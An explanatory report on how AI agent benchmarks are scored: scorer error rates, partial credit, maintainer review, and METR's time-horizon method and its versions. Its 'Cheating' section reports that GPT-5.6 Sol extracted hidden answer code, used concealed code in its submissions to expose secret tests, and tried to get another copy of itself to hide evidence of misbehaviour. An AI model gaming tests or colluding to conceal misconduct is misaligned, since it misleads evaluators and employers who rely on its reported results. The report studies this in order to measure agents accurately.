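If researchers know how often a scorer is wrong, they can estimate the true success rate. Two error rates matter. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the scorer accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it rejects. The accepted attempts consist of the successes that the scorer recognises and the failures that it misses:

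observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate).

If an agent's observed success rate is 60%, and the scorer has a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 5%, the true success rate is (0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%. In 1,000 attempts, the agent would succeed about 462 times. The scorer would accept 439 of those successes and 161 of the 538 failures, for a total of 600 accepted attempts.

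If the two error rates were swapped, the same 60% would imply a true rate of 0.55 / 0.65, or about 85%. We therefore learn little about an agent from knowing that its scorer makes mistakes unless we also know the direction of those mistakes. Their frequency matters too, because in the original example a false-positive rate of 25% would give a true rate of 50%, and one of 35% would give 42%.

Scorer errors can also reverse a comparison between an agent and people. Suppose an agent scores 75% and people score 72%, and the scorer wrongly rejects 5% of successful attempts by either. The scorer also wrongly accepts 5% of people's failed attempts but 30% of the agent's, because the agent has learned what automated checks test. The corrected success rates are 69% for the agent and 74% for people. Correcting GPT-5.4's lead over the OSWorld students in this way would require measuring the scorer's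 error rates for both.

The audits of SWE-bench do not supply these rates, because they count flawed tasks, while the formula uses shares of attempts. An agent can fail a flawed task because its code is bad, so not every failure on such a task is a scoring error. To measure the error rates, researchers have to have experts judge a sample of attempts and compare their verdicts with the scorer's. The number of successful attempts that the scorer rejects must then be divided by the number of all successful attempts, not by the number of all rejected attempts. In the example with a true rate of 85%, the scorer rejects 30% of the successful attempts, but 63% of the attempts it rejects are successful. Using 63% in the formula instead of 30% would give an impossible true rate of 172%.

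### Credit for unfinished work

The original OSWorld scored most tasks as pass or fail. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, introduced partial credit and much longer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to claim back an employee's travel expenses. It reads the company's policy, gathers receipts from emails and bank records, takes account of a new email that arrives while it is working, asks the employee about an inconsistency and submits the claim. Pass-or-fail scoring would give an agent that forgot the last check the same score as one that never opened the form. XLANG Lab therefore divides each of the 108 tasks into an average of about 27 checkpoints and gives credit for each one that the final state of the computer satisfies.

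The best agent in XLANG Lab's tests, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available credit. If it earned full credit on the tasks it completed, it averaged about 43% on the rest. Its errors must also have been concentrated in certain tasks, since an agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints independently 94% of the time would complete about the same share of tasks but earn 94% of the credit. This pattern fits XLANG Lab's finding that agents often drop a stated constraint or miss information that arrives midway.

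The choice of scoring rule can change which agent ranks higher. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report by the model's own developers, gives Qwen-CUA-Max 21.2% completion and 53.3% partial credit. That would put it just ahead of Opus 4.8 on completed tasks and just behind on partial credit, although the lead in completion amounts to less than one task.

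Partial credit is less sensitive to faulty checks than pass-or-fail scoring. If each of 27 checks had a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting good work, a perfect attempt would lose about 1% of its credit on average under partial credit, but would fail 24% of the time under pass-or-fail scoring. XLANG Lab tries to keep faulty checks rare by having two people complete every task and by running several agents on it to find loopholes and correct solutions that the checks reject. In one loophole it describes, the task asks for the shortest walking route, but a scorer that checked only the places along the way would accept a driving route.

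Yet the percentage of checkpoints passed may be a poor guide to how useful the work is. An agent that fills in a whole expense claim but stops before submitting it saves the employee nearly all the effort. Another agent may pass just as many checkpoints but submit the claim with the wrong amount, so the employee has to withdraw it. XLANG Lab sensibly keeps full completion as its main measure. Partial credit helps developers see where an agent goes wrong, but someone deciding whether to use the agent needs to know how long its unfinished work takes to fix.

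### Tests and maintainers

METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimated how long it takes to repair software written by an agent. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. The researchers then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none could be added to the project without substantial extra work.

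Four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, which the projects expect from contributors. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do what the task required. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the projects' own programmers had spent on the tasks on average. These are rough estimates by people who did not maintain the projects, and four attempts are very few. If half of all passing attempts were good enough, four bad ones in a row would still occur about one time in 16.

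A larger follow-up by METR (2026) used real maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Four of them, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between 2024 and late 2025, along with 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They said they would accept only 68% of the human fixes.

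The 68% figure is a reason to be cautious about human scorers. Maintainers differ in taste and standards change, so about a third of work that was once good enough now fails. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. This correction assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good changes and never accept bad ones. If they also accepted some bad changes, the adjusted scores are too high.

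Even after the adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Some of these changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others were only badly written. Whether bad style means the task is unfinished depends on the claim being made. Style matters much more to a project that must maintain the code for ten years than to someone who needs a bug fixed by tonight.

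METR does not take the gap as proof that the models lack the ability, because the models had one attempt each, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the work. Better instructions might also resolve many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for later models.

The study's findings and OpenAI's audit can both be right, although they seem to disagree. METR had the maintainers review some changes that the tests had rejected, and they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 tasks, which suggests that the tests rarely reject good work. OpenAI found flawed tests in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but it audited only tasks that a strong model struggled with, and a change that fails a flawed test can still be wrong. METR's 27 tasks also came from three projects, which did not include pylint or SymPy, the sources of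 OpenAI's examples.

Some work has no automated test. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers, who would be the users, judge the results. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Interpreting that result requires knowing how many human designs the same researchers would find useful, just as interpreting the maintainers' verdicts on AI code requires the 68% baseline.

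### Cheating

Besides the accidental scoring failures described so far, agents can look for ways around the scorer. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. On others, it used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests.

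METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for cheating in its records of the runs, and staff also check by hand. Several people review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them. METR then fits a curve to the results, and the time horizon is the task length at which that curve predicts 50% success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating runs.

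| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its tasks, so the two larger figures are unreliable regardless of cheating.

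Each way of scoring cheating runs implies a guess about what the agent would have done if it had not cheated. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent succeeds honestly 40 times, fails honestly 30 times and cheats 30 times. If it would have solved a share *c* of the cheating runs honestly, its success rate without cheating would be (40 + 30*c*) / 100. Counting the cheating runs as failures sets *c* to 0 and gives 40%, while counting them as successes sets *c* to 1 and gives 70%. Leaving them out gives 40 / 70, or 57%, which is right only if the tasks the agent cheats on are as hard for it as the rest.

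METR normally counts cheating as failure, which seems right for a claim about completed work. The person who set the task wanted working software, and code that passes because the agent found the expected answer is no use on a real project, where there is no hidden answer to find. But this rule can make an agent look less able than it is, because the agent might take a shortcut on a task it could have solved, perhaps to save time. Somebody who wants to know whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous should therefore not treat 11.3 hours as the cautious estimate.

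Agents probably cheat more when they are stuck, so leaving out the runs in which they cheated would keep the easier runs and make the estimate too high. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR also left runs out of its 2025 study, after the agent found some of the original fixes on GitHub, where the projects keep their code. This mattered less there because METR was comparing two scoring methods, not fitting a curve.

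Counting cheating as success can misstate an agent's time horizon, which assigns each success the number of hours a person needs to do the task properly. An agent that exploits a bug in a 20-hour task has not done 20 hours' worth of work, and nobody has measured how long a skilled person would take to find the same bug. The best argument for counting exploits is that finding them takes skill, and that an agent might not know a method is off limits. METR acknowledges that the wording of its instructions can affect how often models cheat, and if a task never ruled out a shortcut, the fault may lie with its designers. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon was 270 hours with cheating counted as success and 11.3 hours without. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours would put the model roughly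 level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the lower end more plausible because other test scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

All three treatments also assume that reviewers catch the cheating. If reviewers missed 6 of the 30 cheating runs in the example and counted the rest as failures, the measured success rate would be 46% instead of 40%. This risk is real with GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR observed the model reasoning about how the test worked, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

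A more direct solution is to close the loophole and run the task again, which replaces the guess about *c* with a measurement. Zhu and colleagues' checklist addresses this in advance by requiring that agents have no access to the answers. Repairing tasks takes time, and a capable agent may find another loophole. Until the repaired tasks are ready, publishing all three estimates, as METR did, is more informative than publishing only one. Evaluators should also report the rate of cheating separately, because an employer can reassign a job that an agent openly failed to do, but may not discover for months that a "finished" job was never done. None of these scores measure the harm an agent can do by breaking into a real system to find an answer.

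## Measuring success by the length of human work

Most benchmarks report the percentage of attempts that a scorer accepted, which means little to somebody who has not seen the tasks. METR's time horizon, measured in minutes or hours, combines the scorer's decisions with how long the tasks take humans.

### From attempts to a time horizon

METR runs an agent six to eight times on each task and records the share of attempts that succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts this share from the time a skilled person needs. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so an increase from one minute to two counts the same as an increase from one hour to two. A logarithmic scale suits these tasks because they range from one second to just under 30 hours.

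In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR gives the formula as

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here t is the time a skilled person takes to do the task, and log is the natural logarithm. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR estimates h and β for each AI model. The parameter h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

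The same formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

A hypothetical agent succeeds in 89% of attempts at half-hour tasks, 67% at two-hour tasks and 33% at eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 8, 2 and ½. The odds fall by a factor of four each time the task gets four times as long, so β is 1. They reach 1, an even chance, at four hours, so h is four hours. The suite in this example has no four-hour tasks, which is possible because a time horizon is a point on a fitted curve.

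An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so the 80% time horizon is h × (¼)^(1/β). For the invented agent that is one hour. If β were 0.5, it would be 15 minutes. Real agents have slopes closer to 0.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The 50% horizon was a record, but the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models. The 80% horizon would have been much more informative for an employer who needed four jobs in five done correctly.

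METR fits the curve by choosing the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It groups similar tasks into about 80 families and gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a 95% confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, of tasks within them and of attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve to each sample.

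The logistic curve is used for convenience, and nobody has shown that agents' success rates follow it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems, also tries a curve on which success decays exponentially with human time. With a 50% horizon of four hours, the exponential curve predicts 25% success on eight-hour tasks and 0.1% on 40-hour tasks, compared with 33% and 9% for the logistic curve with β = 1. On the Project Euler problems, the two curves ranked the models very similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The choice of curve matters more for tasks far longer than the horizon, where there are usually few results to check it against.

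### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a person, not how long the agent takes. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write the code in one go. The long tasks METR has in mind are ones like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier ones. A long list of small jobs does not count as a long task. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each solve one.

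An agent's time horizon also doesn't guarantee how it will do on every task of that length. METR examined GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest.

This pattern appears in many models besides GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. If the standard curve were right and repeated attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a given task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. They actually did so in 83% of cases.

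Like an overall success rate, a time horizon hides this, because METR's curve uses only the share of attempts that succeed. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) therefore examines the individual runs. Runs that METR launched in the same batch might agree because they shared a technical fault. If so, two runs from the same batch should both succeed more often than two runs from different batches. In the current suite, they both succeeded 3.7 percentage points less often, with an interval from 18.2 points less to 8.7 points more. The results therefore show no sign that batches explain the agreement, although the intervals for the strongest models are too wide to conclude much.

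### The series and its versions

METR has changed both its tasks and its analysis since it introduced the measure in March 2025, so a time horizon needs a version number. The original suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Some of the original tasks had been confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR also moved from its own test software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the curve fitting.

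The table shows 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. Both columns predate the March correction.

| AI model | TH1 | TH1.1, January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version 0314 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, version 1106 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
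| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance, but the software also had some effect. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the conference version of METR's original paper, gives a fourth value for o3, about 110 minutes. All four o3 values are well inside the original interval.

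After the March correction, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on TH1.1 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. He gives rounded values of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol followed in June, but METR could not produce a robust figure because the model cheated.

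A doubling time can be estimated from two models in a series like this. In the January TH1.1 results, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That 61-fold increase is 5.9 doublings (log₂ 61) in 29 months, or one every 4.9 months. METR fits a line through all the models that were the best at their release, and the resulting doubling time varies with the period and task suite.

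| Models released | TH1 doubling time | TH1.1 doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with TH1 values for models before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

From 2023 onwards, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter on TH1.1 than on the earlier suite, even though the models are the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which steepened the trend line. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Anyone who quotes a doubling time of 89 days should therefore state the suite and period it comes from.

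The exponential trend is an empirical finding. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so nothing in the method forces the trend to be exponential. METR's original paper compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026, using the much longer tasks described earlier. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes both figures from another news outlet, The Information, so they are weaker evidence than METR's own tables. A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) would fall between the two TH1.1 values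 for recent years, but it would not show whether progress had slowed or sped up, because the tasks have changed again.

Other figures come from extrapolation. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that gives the most powerful available models a horizon of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal index of its models' capabilities. Naam also describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on that index. The rule may well hold for a while beyond the longest tasks METR has used, but checking that would require longer tasks.

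### When agents solve nearly all the long tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described TH1.1 as nearly saturated only weeks after its release. METR can locate the task length at which success falls to 50% only if it has tasks both shorter and longer than that. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

Suppose an evaluator has just two groups of tasks. An agent succeeds on 83% of the one-hour tasks, which is odds of 5, and the evaluator also has five 16-hour tasks, each of which the agent either always or never solves. The curve through the two success rates gives these horizons:

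| 16-hour tasks solved | Slope β | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.73 | 9 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 0.43 | 41 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 0.08 | 480 million hours |

One more solved task raises the estimate from nine hours to 41, and another raises it to about 55,000 years. The last result is absurd because the agent does almost as well on the long tasks as on the short ones, so the curve is nearly flat and reaches 50% only far beyond the data. METR's results are steadier because tasks of many other lengths also constrain the curve, but they too become unstable near the length of the suite's longest tasks. For example, the upper limit for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11,400 hours when its cheating runs are left out.

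More attempts at the same tasks would not solve this. Even if an agent tries five tasks a hundred times each, the subjects of those five tasks may happen to suit it. Longer tasks do help. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimate with TH1 and 2.3 times with TH1.1. But for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added three weeks after releasing TH1.1, Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours, with an upper limit more than five times the estimate. He quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

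The uncertainty is mostly about the upper limit. Successes on tasks of several hours are good evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 can do more than GPT-4 could, and the lower limit of five hours reflects them. METR lacked evidence of how much further the model could go. For the same reason, "at least 16 hours" describes Claude Mythos Preview better than any single number, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

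### METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices

The mistake that METR corrected in March made every curve a little too shallow. Its software had penalized large values of the slope β, a common technique for keeping estimates from becoming extreme. A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which lengthens the horizon. The effect tends to be the opposite for a weak model, which fails on most of the suite. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

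METR then checked how other defensible choices would change the results. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which was the most sensitive to these choices because it was closest to the upper limit of what the task suite can measure.

Agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes or less, and these failures can lengthen the headline 50% horizon. A logistic curve steep enough to fit the longer tasks predicts almost certain success on these short ones, so each failure counts heavily against it and the fitted curve ends up shallower. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

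Other curves avoid this, for example by assuming that an agent always has a small chance of failing, or by giving every model the same slope. Across the reasonable alternatives, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fitting. The curve with one slope for all models did best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

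The choice of tasks mattered more. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research tasks, five of which are in TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these five, which Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised answers. METR suspects instead that the model is good at this kind of problem, in which the agent has to make a program faster or more accurate. If so, the 12-hour horizon is a fair score for this suite, which contains several such problems, but it doesn't reliably indicate how the model would do on work that doesn't involve them.

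Errors in the human times also push up the top horizon estimates, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include some whose times METR overestimated. To gauge the effect, METR added more random errors to the human times, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to times with no error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes with all tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes with private tasks only.

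| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, and adjusted | 5 h 20 min |

The adjustment for errors is very uncertain. When METR added as much error as it thought the times already contained, the horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR also left out the baseliners' failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler later found that including them would raise horizons. The two corrections work in opposite directions, so it would be a mistake to treat 5 hours 20 minutes as the true value.

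Even that lowest figure is inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR concludes that reasonable changes to the analysis generally give results within its published intervals. Most of the changes it tried lower the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raise the 80% horizons. METR regards the selection of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty.

How much an error in the horizon estimate matters depends on how the estimate is used. If the horizon doubles every four months, an estimate that is 40% too high will be correct about two months later, which is acceptable for forecasting. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a ten-hour job this week needs a more accurate estimate, because a 12-hour horizon implies a better than even chance of success and a five-hour horizon implies a worse than even chance.

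### Equal ratios and equal steps

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours because both multiply the horizon by ten. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian concluded that the first rise is much easier for an AI than the second.

They used item-response theory, a set of methods that examiners use to estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. A question counts as hard if even able pupils tend to get it wrong. Here the pupils are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks:

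log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

The chance p that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability α, the task's difficulty θ and a slope β that all models share. METR's formula is the special case in which θ is the logarithm of human time, so that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with

θ = f(log t) + a family effect + a task effect.

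The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, whose shape is fitted to the results but can never slope downward. The other two terms account for families of tasks, and single tasks, that are harder or easier than their length implies. The model also accounts for the fact that repeated attempts tend to agree, so eight identical results count for less than eight independent ones would.

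To test whether the extra freedom improved predictions, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the model to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group. On average, both this model and a simpler one with only the spline predicted better on all 12 measures than the best of METR's variants, the logistic curve with one slope for all AI models. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of roughly 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest AI models, the three methods gave nearly the same curves, so the reanalysis barely changes the latest horizons.

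The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take a person 25 minutes were barely harder for these AI models than tasks that take 3 minutes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of human time adds 1 unit of difficulty outside the flat stretch and 0.1 units within it. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds 0.33 units, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours adds 3.3. If AI ability rose by one unit every four months, the first step would take about six weeks and the second more than a year. On METR's chart, progress would seem fast and then slow, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

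Nguyen and Fithian's estimates from the data show the same thing. At every task length, the chance of success differs much less between a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon than it does between models further along the chart, so it would be wrong to describe the second model as nearly four times as capable. The flat stretch could be due to the AI models or to the task suite. METR assembled its tasks from three collections, and if the harder short tasks came from one and the easier medium-length tasks from another, human time would appear to matter less at the lengths where the collections meet.

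The overall trend holds despite this criticism. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities α without converting them into human time, and rescaled them to fit METR's chart, the two series were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.998. METR's straight-line method uses each model's results across the whole suite, so one flat stretch barely affects it. METR may therefore have measured general ability on its tasks rather well, while its conversion of that ability into human time was unreliable between 2 and 30 minutes.

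Direct measurements of ability are hard to interpret because α has no natural unit. A person can picture a four-hour task but not an ability of 1.7. Equal steps in α are equal only by the convention of using log-odds, and Lewis's objection that test scores do not show how much better one system is than another also applies to these steps. Nguyen and Fithian suggest keeping the time horizon and publishing the conversion curve beside it, so that readers can see where a given ratio of times represents a large step and where it represents a small one.

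Their analysis assumes that METR's tasks represent real work and that the human times are accurate. It also stops at about 30 hours, where TH1.1 ends. Beyond that, f could be straight, flat or steep. If 40-hour and 400-hour tasks were about equally hard for an AI, models might progress from one to the other in a few months, and the chart would show a sharp acceleration. If the longer tasks needed some ability that the shorter ones don't test, horizons could stall even while models kept improving at everything METR had measured. A forecast that extends the present line to tasks lasting months or years assumes that f stays straight over that range, which only results on tasks of those lengths can confirm.

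## How measured completion compares with real work

Test tasks differ from jobs in more than length. When METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, it listed several other differences, some of which Witkin quotes. Software can score all of METR's tasks automatically, so they leave little room for value judgements. The agent has nobody to coordinate or compete with. It seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and few tasks have penalties for mistakes. Lee adds that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks, that it can be unclear what needs doing, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

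### What test tasks leave out

Test designers specify the goal because a scorer needs something definite to check. At work, a manager who asks for "a better onboarding page" may not have decided what "better" means, and an agent that guesses can do the wrong task well. Its test score will then overestimate its success at work. The score can also be too low, because an agent can ask questions at work but not in most tests, so when a test's instructions are accidentally vague, as in some SWE-bench tasks, the agent has to guess and the scorer fails a sensible guess.

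A job also depends on background knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which customer always pays late, whereas a test has to contain everything an outsider needs. An agent without this knowledge will do worse than its test score suggests, but one that can search the company's messages, documents and old code may do better. Background knowledge also affects the human baseline, as the gap between METR's contractors and maintainers showed.

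Other people can make an agent's task harder or help it succeed. The models in AppSci-Bench uncovered fewer of a simulated customer's unstated requirements than people did, which is a bad sign for work that consists largely of finding out what somebody wants. But a colleague who notices after ten minutes that the agent has misread the request can turn a failure into a success, and the agent's success rate then partly reflects the colleague's work.

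An agent in a test usually gains nothing by using less than its full budget, whereas a researcher who shares computers with colleagues has to choose which experiments to run. Tests can also limit resources too strictly. The step limit alone could more than halve o3's score on OSWorld, and an employer might have let the agent continue.

Whether mistakes can be undone can matter more than any of this. Suppose a job has 20 steps and an agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake on each. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, it finishes with no uncorrected errors in 0.995²⁰, or 90%, of attempts. If every step instead sends an email to a customer that can't be unsent, the same agent finishes without an error in only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of attempts. Having a person review each email before it goes out would bring the rate back up, but would take that person's time.

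Benchmarks mostly leave out work whose success takes months to judge, such as choosing a research direction. Training mostly leaves it out too, because developers improve agents through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and, according to Newsroom America, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Benchmarks therefore contain a lot of the work that agents have practised most, and if this omission biases scores, it almost certainly raises them.

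### OpenAI's own research tasks

One way around these problems is to measure agents on work that people give them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported success rates for coding agents on tasks from the company's researchers. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

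OpenAI described an earlier version of the measurement in a September post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An "agentic classifier", itself an AI system, judged whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimates of how long a person would need, not by measured times like those of METR's baseliners. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Naam mentions in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated the method for November, so some details may have changed.

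Leaving out uncertain outcomes could shift the completion rate by several percentage points. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 47 fail and 13 are unclear, the reported rate is 40 out of 87, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%. The unclear cases probably also include much of the open-ended work that benchmarks leave out.

Whether a success can include human help matters more. According to the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention by a person, so an agent could evidently "succeed" with help. The November headline concerns tasks that agents complete "on their own", which TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* takes to mean without human intervention. If agents succeed at 40% of long tasks with help allowed, and half of those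 successes need help, the unaided rate is 20%. A reader comparing the September and November figures could therefore mistake a change of definition for a change in the agents. A count of interventions also doesn't distinguish approving a command, which takes a second, from rewriting a faulty experiment, which can take an afternoon.

Success varied widely with the kind of work. The table's figures are OpenAI's, except the two for technical questions and environments, which come from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

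| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

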